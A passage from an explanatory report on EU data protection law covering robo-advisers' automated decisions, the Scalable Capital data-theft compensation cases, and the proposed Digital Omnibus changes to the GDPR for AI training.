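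Article 22 probably covers the automated management of substantial savings. A firm could answer that its client chose an automated service and can leave at any time, whereas a rejected borrower gets no loan, but a client who has handed over the trading may notice a mistake only after losing money.

The SCHUFA judgment gives little support for applying Article 22 to mere advice, because another company relied on the score in that case to decide about the applicant, whereas a client who receives advice decides for herself. The judgment would be more directly relevant if her bank bought risk scores from a separate company that was itself a controller, and followed them almost automatically.

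If Article 22 does apply, the firm can probably rely on the exception for contracts, but Ines can then demand human review. If the software uses data about her illness, Article 22(4) also requires her explicit consent or a law that permits that use in the substantial public interest.

The second case shows how much the firm must explain. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract for €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The information she later received suggested that her credit standing was very good. In February 2025 the CJEU held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result may be enough.

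The portfolio formula above would therefore be a poor answer to Ines. It would be better to tell her, "You said you would sell after a loss of 20 per cent. If you had said you would wait, you would have been in category 4, with 75 per cent in shares." If the firm considers part of the explanation a trade secret, it can't simply refuse to provide it, but must submit the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests. National law can't impose a general rule excluding such information. According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to challenge the decision.

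Ines should ask for this explanation and a copy of her data before she asks for erasure. Once the firm has deleted her answers, it may no longer be able to reconstruct her score.

### Little evidence on compliance

There is little research on how robo-advisers handle personal data, and most of it is old. The most detailed study, *Promise not fulfilled* (Dorfleitner, Hornuf and Kreppmeier, 2023), compares the privacy statements of 276 German financial technology companies, 17 of them robo-advisers, before and after the GDPR took effect in May 2018. The statements date from late 2017 and autumn 2018.

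The typical statement grew from about 1,200 to 2,600 words and became harder to read. On average, the companies mentioned 24 per cent of the types of data on the researchers' list, up from 21 per cent. Their average score for transparency, which included whether they said how long they stored data, stayed at about 0.3 out of 1. Dorfleitner and colleagues concluded that the GDPR had broadly failed to make these companies' use of data clear to their customers.

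The longer lists of data may partly reflect more honest disclosure, because the researchers assumed that a company did not collect what it did not mention. They also tested only what companies wrote, a few months after the law took effect, and the main results don't separate robo-advisers from payment services or crowdfunding platforms. *FinTech and Data Privacy in Germany* (Hornuf and Dorfleitner, 2020) summarises an earlier book by two of the researchers, which used statements from 505 companies. That book is the source of the same data, so it does not independently confirm the results.

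Evidence on whether companies actually delete data comes from budgeting apps rather than robo-advisers. For Exposing the Invisible's *What do fintech apps know about you*, investigators requested data from budgeting apps available in Europe. One company sent them the data of a stranger who had stopped using the app years earlier, which it had kept beyond its own time limit. Automatic expiry would have prevented this, though one case is little evidence of how common the problem is. The *Robo Advice Report 2020*, from the investors' association BETTER FINANCE, tested the suitability of robo-advisers' recommendations but not their privacy practices.

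Financial regulators have focused on who is responsible for AI and how many firms use it. According to CMS, ESMA issued its first formal guidance on AI in retail investment services in May 2024. Under that guidance, a firm's management remains responsible for decisions, whether people or AI tools make them (FX News Group's *ESMA issues guidance to firms using AI in investment services*).

ESMA and national authorities surveyed firms in the third quarter of 2025 and received 728 responses. ESMA's *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026) reports 836 uses of AI, including 86 chatbots but only two cases of robo-advice. ESMA concluded that existing financial rules seem adequate for now, with more detail where necessary.

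The figure of two probably understates automated advice. Firms may not count a fixed scoring formula as AI, and 44 per cent of the responses came from Portugal and Malta, compared with ten firms from Germany. The survey also found that 49 per cent of firms use internal data to train or adjust models, but it doesn't show how much of that data comes from clients or whether the firms can remove a former client's answers.

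In July 2026 ESMA and the EU's banking and insurance authorities issued a joint statement on the most advanced AI models. ESMA (2026) describes it as a call for better governance and consistent supervision of the risks to financial firms' computer systems, so it concerns security rather than advice.

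## Scalable Capital: a data theft at a robo-adviser and the claims for compensation

In 2020 unknown intruders copied 389,000 records on 33,200 clients from the document archive of Scalable Capital, a Munich robo-adviser founded in 2014. Many clients sued for compensation, and two of their cases went to the EU Court of Justice (CJEU).

### An old key in a supplier's backup

Until the end of 2015, Scalable bought cloud services from an IT company that held access credentials for Scalable's systems. Scalable did not change the credentials when the contract ended because it expected the supplier to delete them. *Schadensersatzbegehren nach unbefugtem Zugriff Dritter auf personenbezogene Daten*, the judgment of the Munich Regional Court (LG München I) of 9 March 2023, names the supplier once, as CodeShip.

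Attackers later broke into the supplier's systems and found the credentials, which Scalable said were in a backup. They used the credentials to enter the archive on 15 and 16 April, 5 and 6 August, and 10 and 11 October 2020. The court found in LG München I's *Kein Schadensersatz bei Verstoß gegen DS-GVO* (2024) that on 30 September, ten days before the last theft, the supplier had sent out a warning about the attack. Scalable replied that it had not realised the attack concerned it, because the warning was addressed only to current customers.

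On 19 October Scalable wrote to the clients affected. The thieves had taken names, addresses, dates of birth, bank account numbers, tax numbers, copies of identity cards and portrait photos, though the items varied by client. The letter, quoted in LG München I's *Schadensersatz bei Datenabfluss aus dem Datenbestand eines Finanzdienstleisters* (2021), also mentioned account reports and information from the suitability assessment. For a client like Ines, the assessment could include her income and her tolerance for losses.

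Claimants cited the prosecutors' file as evidence that someone had offered the data on the darknet, a hidden part of the internet, and that the thieves had tried to get loans in clients' names. Scalable said it knew of no client who had suffered a loss through misuse of the data.

### What Article 32 required

Article 32 of the GDPR requires controllers and processors to take technical and organisational measures to keep data secure enough for the risk. They must weigh the same factors as under Article 25. The article lists encryption, pseudonymisation and regular testing as possible measures. It does not require perfect security, so a theft alone does not prove a breach of the article.

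Munich judges nevertheless found a breach in 2021, 2023 and 2024. Scalable had argued that it could not supervise what the supplier deleted. The judges thought this was why Scalable should have changed the credentials itself, and that an online firm should know its suppliers make backups. In a second judgment from March 2023, LG München I (2023) compared Scalable to a landlord who lets a former tenant keep the key and does not ask what happens to it.

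Article 25 leads to the same result, because a firm can plan for the end of a contract when it first gives a supplier access, for example by issuing each supplier separate credentials that expire with the contract. The following table shows what different measures would have prevented.

| Measure | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Changing the credentials at the end of 2015 | Prevents all three thefts |
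| Changing them after the warning of 30 September 2020 | Prevents only the October theft |
| Deleting files as soon as their retention periods end | Protects very few clients |
| Moving former clients' files to an archive the supplier could never open | Protects former clients |

Deletion would have helped little because the firm was young. Scalable said the stolen files were PDFs that it had to archive by law, and that the archive contained no client data in 2015. If a client left in January 2016 and the firm had to keep her identity documents for five years, it could not have deleted them before January 2021. The judges did not examine whether the law required Scalable to keep every file. Leitmeyer reported in *Scalable Capital must pay damages for data theft* (2021) that the thieves took data on former clients as well as active ones. The former clients' files did not need to be in the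 same archive as those of active clients.

By Scalable's own account, every stolen document entered the archive after the supplier had stopped needing access to it. If Scalable had changed the credentials, the copy in the supplier's backup would no longer have worked.

### Scalable's defence

Scalable described itself as collateral damage from an attack on another company. It argued that nobody had exploited a flaw in its own software, that it had chosen the supplier carefully, and that the contract obliged the supplier to delete the credentials. It added that no rule required firms to change credentials regularly and that experts sometimes advise against it. Scalable also had a certificate for its security management, and said that the Bavarian data protection authority had found no breach and had not opened proceedings for a fine.

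The advice against changing credentials frequently concerns routine changes, and the end of a contract is a specific reason to change them. The judges treated the certificate as only one factor and noted that Scalable had not shown what the auditors or the authority had examined. Scalable's general security may well have been good, and the judges accepted that leaving the credentials unchanged was a single failure, but they considered it serious enough to breach Article 32 even if everything else was in order. Scalable had not shown that changing the credentials would have been too burdensome, and it managed to change them after the theft.

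The firm offered clients a year of credit monitoring and the cost of a new identity card. These offers were useful, but a new card does not change a client's date of birth, signature or face.

### From €2,500 to nothing

Article 82 gives anyone who suffers damage from a breach of the GDPR a right to compensation. The damage can be material, such as money lost to a fraudster, or non-material, such as distress.

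On 9 December 2021 the Munich Regional Court awarded one client €2,500 for non-material damage. It reasoned that the stolen data was so extensive and sensitive that the court had to assume identity theft. It considered both that nobody had yet misused the data to his disadvantage and that compensation should deter companies. JD Supra's *Pain and suffering for a data breach* calls this the first decision of its kind in Europe and notes that EuGD, a German consumer organisation, represented the client.

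Scalable appealed but then withdrew, so the award became final without a ruling from a higher court, according to Fieldfisher's *Mass privacy claims postponed*. Scalable also withdrew its appeal in Cologne, where another client had won €1,200 (Anwaltskanzlei Lenné, *Berufung zurückgezogen*, 2023).

Other clients received no money for the same theft. One reported more than 800 spam emails, but his email address and phone number had also been stolen in at least three other incidents. Another told the court calmly that he rarely got spam calls and had replaced his identity card only because it had expired. A third did not attend the hearing, and the judge noticed that his lawyers had described his worries in almost the same words as those of many other clients.

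In these three cases the court still declared Scalable liable for financial losses that the theft may cause in future. The declaration protects the client against the normal limitation period, which matters because a thief can use a copied signature years later. The client would still have to prove that the loss came from this theft.

### The EU Court's judgment of June 2024

Two other clients sued in Munich's local court, which asked the CJEU how to calculate compensation. Scalable argued that an abstract loss of control over data, without concrete consequences, is not damage, because otherwise every breach of the GDPR would automatically count as damage. It also asked the CJEU to anonymise the proceedings, but the CJEU's President refused.

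Under the CJEU's judgment of 20 June 2024 in *Scalable Capital* (joined cases C-182/22 and C-189/22), a claim for compensation requires a breach of the GDPR, damage, and a causal link between them. The damage does not have to reach a minimum level of seriousness.

Compensation must cover the damage in full but may not punish the company, which is the purpose of fines under Article 83. National courts therefore cannot increase an award because a company was grossly negligent or acted deliberately. The Court noted that the right to compensation may discourage further breaches, but judges may not increase an award for that purpose either.

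The CJEU disagreed with the local court and held that damage from a loss of data is not by nature less serious than a physical injury. A court may still award a small sum if it fully compensates for minor damage.

The Court also distinguished data theft from identity theft. Identity theft means that someone has misused a person's identity, for instance by applying for a loan in her name. Possessing a copy of her identity card isn't enough. However, a client can claim compensation for the theft of her data even if no identity theft follows.

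The Munich court's reasoning for the €2,500 award therefore no longer holds in two respects. The court assumed identity theft because of the type and amount of data stolen, and it used compensation as a deterrent. A court today could still award €2,500, but it would have to base the amount on what the client suffered.

### Awards for loss of control

The CJEU let national courts set the amounts. On 18 November 2024 Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof (BGH), ruled in a case about the scraping (large-scale automated copying) of Facebook profiles that loss of control over personal data is damage in itself. According to Zoppel's summary in *Aktuelle Rsp zum Schadenersatz bei Datenschutzverletzungen*, the amount depends on how sensitive the data are and on the type and duration of the loss, and about €100 is typically appropriate in scraping cases.

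Horn and Schmalenberger's *Kontrollverlust über Facebook-Daten* (2025) notes that claimants need to supply little individual detail when a breach affects many people in the same way. The standard wording that annoyed the Munich judge is therefore less of an obstacle. Loschelder's *Leitentscheidung des BGH im Scraping-Komplex* (2024) reports that claimants' lawyers celebrated the easier proof, while defendants' lawyers called it a sham victory because the sums were so low.

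Later rulings have mostly stayed near that level:

| Court and date | What happened to the data | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Munich appeal court, probably September 2025 | Scraped from Facebook and published on the darknet | €200 |
| Nuremberg appeal court, June 2025 | Phone number linked only to an invented name | None |
| Munich appeal court, December 2025 | Processed through third-party tools without sufficient consent | €250 |

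heise online's *Meta Scraping* reports the €200 award. The ruling is probably OLG München's *Zeitliche Anwendbarkeit der Datenschutzgrundverordnung bei Scraping-Fällen* (2025), under which the platform has to give details of when the scraping happened, because users cannot see its technical records. The other two are OLG Nürnberg's *Kein immaterieller Schadensersatz bei Datenschutzverstoß bzgl. Fantasienamen* (2025) and OLG München's *Ansprüche bei Verarbeitung personenbezogener Daten durch Plattformen und Drittanbieter-Tools nach DSGVO* (2025).

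The BGH has also limited compensation claims. In January 2025 it followed the *Scalable Capital* judgment and held that compensation has no deterrent or punitive function (BGH, 2025). In May it ruled out compensation for a purely hypothetical risk of data misuse (BGH, 2025). Scalable's clients would have a stronger case because intruders copied their files.

The BGH's ruling of 11 November 2025 comes closest to the facts at Scalable. The streaming service Deezer ended its contract with a supplier on 1 December 2019, and thieves later stole Deezer users' data from that supplier and offered them on the darknet (2B Advice, 2026). The court confirmed that the mere loss of control over data is damage (Clyde & Co, *GDPR damages after darknet publication*, 2026). Unlike Deezer's former supplier, Scalable's held only the means of access to the data.

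According to the German data protection association GDD (2026), a controller must do everything the circumstances require to ensure that a supplier actually returns or deletes the data after the contract ends. The German research network DFN (2026) titled its article on the ruling "Never trust your processor" (translated). A shop that changes its chatbot supplier should therefore obtain proof that the old supplier has deleted the shop's conversation logs, and revoke that supplier's access itself.

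Copies of identity cards and tax numbers are more sensitive than a phone number, so €100 would probably be too little for many of Scalable's clients. But the BGH changed direction too late to help most of them. The German limitation period is normally three years from the end of the year in which a person learns of the claim, so clients who received Scalable's letter in October 2020 generally had to sue by the end of 2023, almost 11 months before the BGH's first ruling on loss of control.

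### Do claims or fines give firms more reason to act?

In early 2022 a law firm that represents claimants multiplied the first award by the number of clients and got more than €80 million (Anwaltskanzlei Lenné, *Präzedenzfall*, 2022). The total depends heavily on the size of the award and how many people claim.

| Award per client | All 33,200 clients claim | 5 per cent claim (1,660 clients) |
|---|---|---|
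| €100 | €3.32 million | €166,000 |
| €250 | €8.3 million | €415,000 |
| €1,200 | €39.84 million | €1.99 million |
| €2,500 | €83 million | €4.15 million |

In one of the Munich judgments of March 2023, the court warned that automatic five-figure payments to every client could threaten a company's existence. That concern was reasonable at €10,000 per client, when Scalable would have owed €332 million, but it is much less convincing at €100.

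The second column is unrealistic because most people never sue. In all three Munich cases without an award, the client had to pay at least 84 per cent of the costs. Few people would take that risk for €100. Organisations that bring many similar claims can reduce the cost for each client, but they need enough clients to sign up before the limitation period ends.

A breach of Article 32 carries the lower of the GDPR's two maximum fines, or the higher one if the regulator also finds a breach of the security principle in Article 5. Scalable was apparently not fined. Fines can also be successfully challenged, as OpenAI's was in Italy.

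For a rough comparison, France's regulator fined the telecoms companies Free Mobile €27 million and Free €15 million after a 2024 data breach that affected about 24 million customers, partly for weak security and for having no deletion plan (ADVANT Beiten, *Datenschutz Ticker Januar 2026*, 2026). Together, the fines come to €1.75 per customer. At that rate, Scalable would have paid €58,100. Successful claims of €100 each by 581 clients, fewer than 2 per cent of those affected, would cost it as much. Regulators do not calculate fines per customer, though, and would probably set a higher rate for a small firm that lost copies of identity cards.

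Private claims can therefore cost a firm more than a fine if a few per cent of its clients sue, even when awards are low. They also led to a finding of negligence where, by Scalable's account, the regulator had found nothing wrong. But a firm can't predict whether hundreds of clients will sue or only a handful, and a regulator can order it to fix its security before anyone has suffered damage. Changing the credentials in 2015 would have taken some work and perhaps briefly interrupted Scalable's service, but it would have cost far less than even the lowest total in the table.

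## Proposed changes to the GDPR for AI

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR through the Digital Omnibus, a package that also covers cookies, data sharing and reports of security incidents. Several of the GDPR amendments concern AI and could change what a chatbot provider may do with Ines's messages.

The Commission presents the package as simplification that will make European firms more competitive. In *A Digital Omnibus*, a study for the European Parliament, Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė (2026) cite the Commission's estimate that administrative costs would fall by at least €1 billion a year. That estimate includes a separate proposal on the EU's AI Act, so it is a poor measure of the value of the GDPR amendments, which Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė consider the most far-reaching part of the package.

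### What the Commission proposed

A proposed Article 88c would let a firm rely on legitimate interest instead of consent when using personal data to build or run AI is "necessary for the interests of the controller", as quoted by SealMetrics, a software vendor. The firm would still have to weigh its interests against those of the people concerned, according to *The Digital Omnibus and AI* (2026), an article by a privacy professional on ztfr.eu. It would also have to limit the data it used, tell people more and give them an unconditional right to object. That right would help Ines, who must currently give reasons relating to her own situation and can still be refused if the firm has compelling grounds.

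The Commission also wants a new exception in Article 9 for special category data that end up in AI training sets. A firm would have to try to avoid collecting such data and remove any it found. If removal took disproportionate effort, the firm could leave the data in place but would have to keep them out of the AI's answers and away from third parties. The exception would lift only the ban in Article 9, so the firm would still need a legal basis under Article 6.

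The proposed changes would narrow the definition of personal data. Information would not count as personal data for an organisation that lacks "means reasonably likely to be used" to identify the person. If the shoe shop replaced Ines's name with a code before sending her message to the AI laboratory, the message would remain personal data for the shop, which has the key, but might not be for the laboratory. Supporters say the change only writes existing case law into the GDPR. Critics reply that the protection of the same text would depend on the technical abilities of whoever holds it.

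Under the proposal, firms could also refuse a person's request for a copy of their data, or charge for it, if the person wanted the copy for a purpose other than data protection. At present, people don't have to give a reason. If a robo-adviser's client suspected bad advice and requested her file in order to sue, the firm could try to refuse on that ground. Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė note that firms would have to guess people's motives.

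The Commission wanted to clarify the exception for contracts in Article 22 so that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. This would make it easier for a robo-adviser to defend fully automated portfolio management, although clients could still demand human review.

### Objections from regulators, companies and campaigners

The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU institutions' use of data, published a joint opinion in February 2026. According to the law firm Legance (2026), they firmly opposed the new definition and concluded that it contradicted established case law. In *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, White quotes the EDPS, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, as saying that the definition "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

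Commentators are more divided on whether Article 88c would change anything. The EDPB's opinion of December 2024 already accepts legitimate interest as a possible basis for training AI. The ztfr.eu article therefore describes Article 88c as a clarification that leaves the hardest part, the balancing of interests, unchanged. The campaign network EDRi fears that Article 88c would create a presumption in favour of reusing data on a large scale. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) calls on lawmakers to reject the whole proposal. The proposed text creates no such presumption, but EDRi's concern is reasonable because a court may assume that lawmakers meant an added article about AI to have some effect.

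SealMetrics makes the usual argument for the change, that no developer can obtain consent from everyone mentioned in billions of pieces of text, and that legal uncertainty has discouraged investment in Europe. But in a survey of 114 senior compliance professionals in Ireland's financial sector, 64 per cent opposed letting organisations use personal data for AI without first obtaining consent (Kitson, 2026, *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy*). The sample is small, but these are the people who would apply the new rules at banks and investment firms.

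### The governments' changes

The European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, must both agree to the proposal. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dated 20 February, was the governments' first redraft. It removed the new definition of personal data, and EDRi reports that it also removed the change to Article 22.

In the Council of the EU's *Consultation on Omnibus VII (GDPR/P2B/ePrivacy) Digital rules* (2026), a collection of written comments, France welcomed the return to the current definition. Poland did too, but remained open to addressing the problem in some other way. In a further set of comments published by the Council of the EU (2026), Latvia objected to the exception for sensitive data because it would benefit a single technology. This is a good objection, because if Ines mentioned her illness in an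 email to the shoe shop, the shop could get the exception for an AI training set containing that sentence but not for its email archive.

A June draft brought back the idea behind the narrower definition, with a safeguard for data passed to someone who might be able to identify the person, according to the transatlantic business chamber EACCNY. Governments were due to agree on their position that month, but AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that Germany and seven other countries asked for more time. AAVIT, which had signed a joint appeal with more than 30 other industry associations, welcomed the delay. By September the governments had moved the idea from the definition to a rule on pseudonymised data, MLex reported.

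They agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German account of the text, describes most of the changes listed in the right-hand column below.

| Subject | First compromise, February 2026 | Negotiating position, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate interest for AI | Still in the text | Kept, as Article 88bis |
| Sensitive data in training sets | Still in the text | Only for data that are there incidentally and as a residue |
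| Definition of personal data | Current definition restored | Current definition kept, with a new Article 25a on pseudonymised data |
| Requests for a copy of one's data | Changes to people's rights still in the text | Easier to refuse unfounded or excessive requests, but unclear by how much |
| Automated decisions | Change dropped | No change reported |

Under Article 25a, pseudonymised data would not be personal data for a third party that cannot identify the person. They would become personal data again if that party passed them to someone who can. A processor would still be bound by the GDPR, so the laboratory would not benefit while it only answered customers on the shop's behalf. It might benefit if it received pseudonymised conversations to train its own model, but a conversation that described Ines in enough detail would still identify her.

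The position satisfied neither side. In June, Barczentewicz (2026) had already complained in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* that the Council's drafts gave more power to the regulators whose strict interpretations had made reform necessary. That criticism still applies to the October text, which calls for the EDPB to explain how to pseudonymise and anonymise data.

noyb's *AI* (2026) calls the text a "digital expropriation" and argues that it would make almost any use of personal data for AI automatically lawful. In KIberblick's account, however, firms must still balance their interests against those of the people concerned. The February compromise also said in its introductory recitals that all the other conditions for legitimate interest would continue to apply. noyb is more convincing when it argues that the safeguards in Article 88bis add little, because they refer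 to duties and rights that the GDPR already contains.

noyb also counts Germany among the text's supporters. But Germany voted against it, together with Austria and Estonia, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). KIberblick reports that the German government's main complaint was weak protection of trade secrets, so its vote was not primarily a vote against AI training.

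### Where the proposal stands in December 2026

None of these amendments is law. The Council of the EU has confirmed the governments' position, but negotiations between the institutions cannot begin until the Parliament has adopted its own. The Parliament's industry and civil liberties committees share responsibility for the proposal, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*.

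EU lawmakers' joint draft report of June on the Digital Omnibus largely keeps the GDPR's safeguards on people's rights and automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Members have since proposed more than 1,000 amendments on data protection and online privacy, which noyb analysed in *Ranking* (2026).

Rudl expected the Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, but that date now looks doubtful. On 7 December 2026 the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that the Parliament had paused its talks because of disagreements within its largest group, the centre-right EPP. Civil society groups are still trying to stop the amendments. On the proposal's first anniversary, a large coalition urged lawmakers in LDH's *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un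 appel* (2026) not to sacrifice people's rights for simplification.

A separate regulation with almost the same name, the Digital Omnibus on AI, amends the AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risks. The Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on it on 7 May 2026, according to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026), and it entered into force on 27 July, according to Digital Policy Alert. It postpones obligations for high-risk AI systems and bans sexual deepfakes, as Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. It also allows firms to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. It does not amend the GDPR or give chatbot providers a general permission to train on messages about illness.

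### A chatbot trained on messages about illness

Suppose a shop wants to train a chatbot on a year of customer chats. At 1,000 chats a day, it has 365,000. If one in a hundred mentions an illness, 3,650 contain health data. A filter that catches 95 per cent of these leaves about 180 in the training set, including one in which a customer, Ines, mentions her multiple sclerosis.

Today the shop needs explicit consent to train on those 180 chats, as the Belgian authority's order on companion chatbots confirms. If the shop cannot separate them from the rest, Article 9 may apply to all the chats under the EU Court's judgment against Meta.

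The outcome would probably be different under the Council's text. The shop did not seek health data and removed what it could find, so the remaining messages are in the training data only incidentally. The shop could train on them without explicit consent if it also met the conditions for legitimate interest. If an employee later came across Ines's message, the shop would have to delete it. If the message had already influenced the model and the shop could not remove it from the model, the shop would have to keep it out of the chatbot's answers.

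The exception could also solve a legal problem with the filter, which has to process sensitive messages to find them. A law that requires firms to remove health data would presumably allow them to look for it.

A companion chatbot would benefit much less. Its users talk about therapy and medication because the product is designed to encourage this, so the company can hardly call those messages incidental. The ztfr.eu article adds that the exception in the Commission's version applies only if the company does not need the sensitive data for its purpose. A company that wants its chatbot to respond well to someone with depression needs conversations about depression. It would still need explicit consent, and the Belgian authority would probably have reached the same result.

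The company could reply that it only wants its chatbot to write more fluently and that the information about illnesses is a by-product. The outcome would then depend on how regulators or courts interpret "incidental". Snap would have a weaker argument because it said it used the text of queries to choose advertisements.

### A request to be removed from a model

Ines's sister mentioned Ines's illness in a blog post, and an AI laboratory trained a model on it. Ines asks the laboratory to erase her data. The Digital Omnibus would leave Article 17 itself unchanged, so she would still need one of that article's grounds for erasure.

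At present she can object to the training, or argue that the laboratory used her health data unlawfully because no exception in Article 9 applied. The Council's text would weaken the second argument if the sentence had entered the training set incidentally. But her request would show the laboratory where the sentence was, and it would then have to delete the sentence from its training data. The result for the stored copy of the blog post would therefore be the same as today.

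The trained model is harder to assess. If it contains Ines's data, current law requires the laboratory to erase them, although regulators accept output filters in practice. Under the Council's text, a laboratory that could not delete the sentence would have to prevent it from appearing in answers or reaching third parties. Ines would probably get a filter under either set of rules, but the Council's text would make it harder for her to demand retraining because it expressly allows the alternative.

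She could answer that this rule belongs to Article 9 and does not limit her right to erasure after a successful objection. The exception lets a firm process sensitive data where Article 9 would otherwise prohibit it, but does not expressly allow the firm to keep the data when someone has another ground for erasure. If the negotiators do not clarify this, a court may have to settle it.

The new rule would also help Ines in some ways. According to the ztfr.eu article, a mid-2026 Council draft required firms to check regularly that their safeguards worked and to document the results throughout the AI system's life. If the final law kept this requirement, a regulator could ask the laboratory for evidence that its filter still blocked the sentence after an update. A laboratory that publishes its model's weights would find it especially hard to comply, because anyone who downloads them can run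 the model without the filter.

If the blog post had mentioned only that Ines took part in a charity run, the exception for sensitive data would not matter. She would have to object under Article 21, as she would today. For ordinary personal data like this, the Commission's proposal would let her object without giving reasons, which is a stronger right than the current GDPR gives her. The Council's version appears to replace this with a reference to the existing right.
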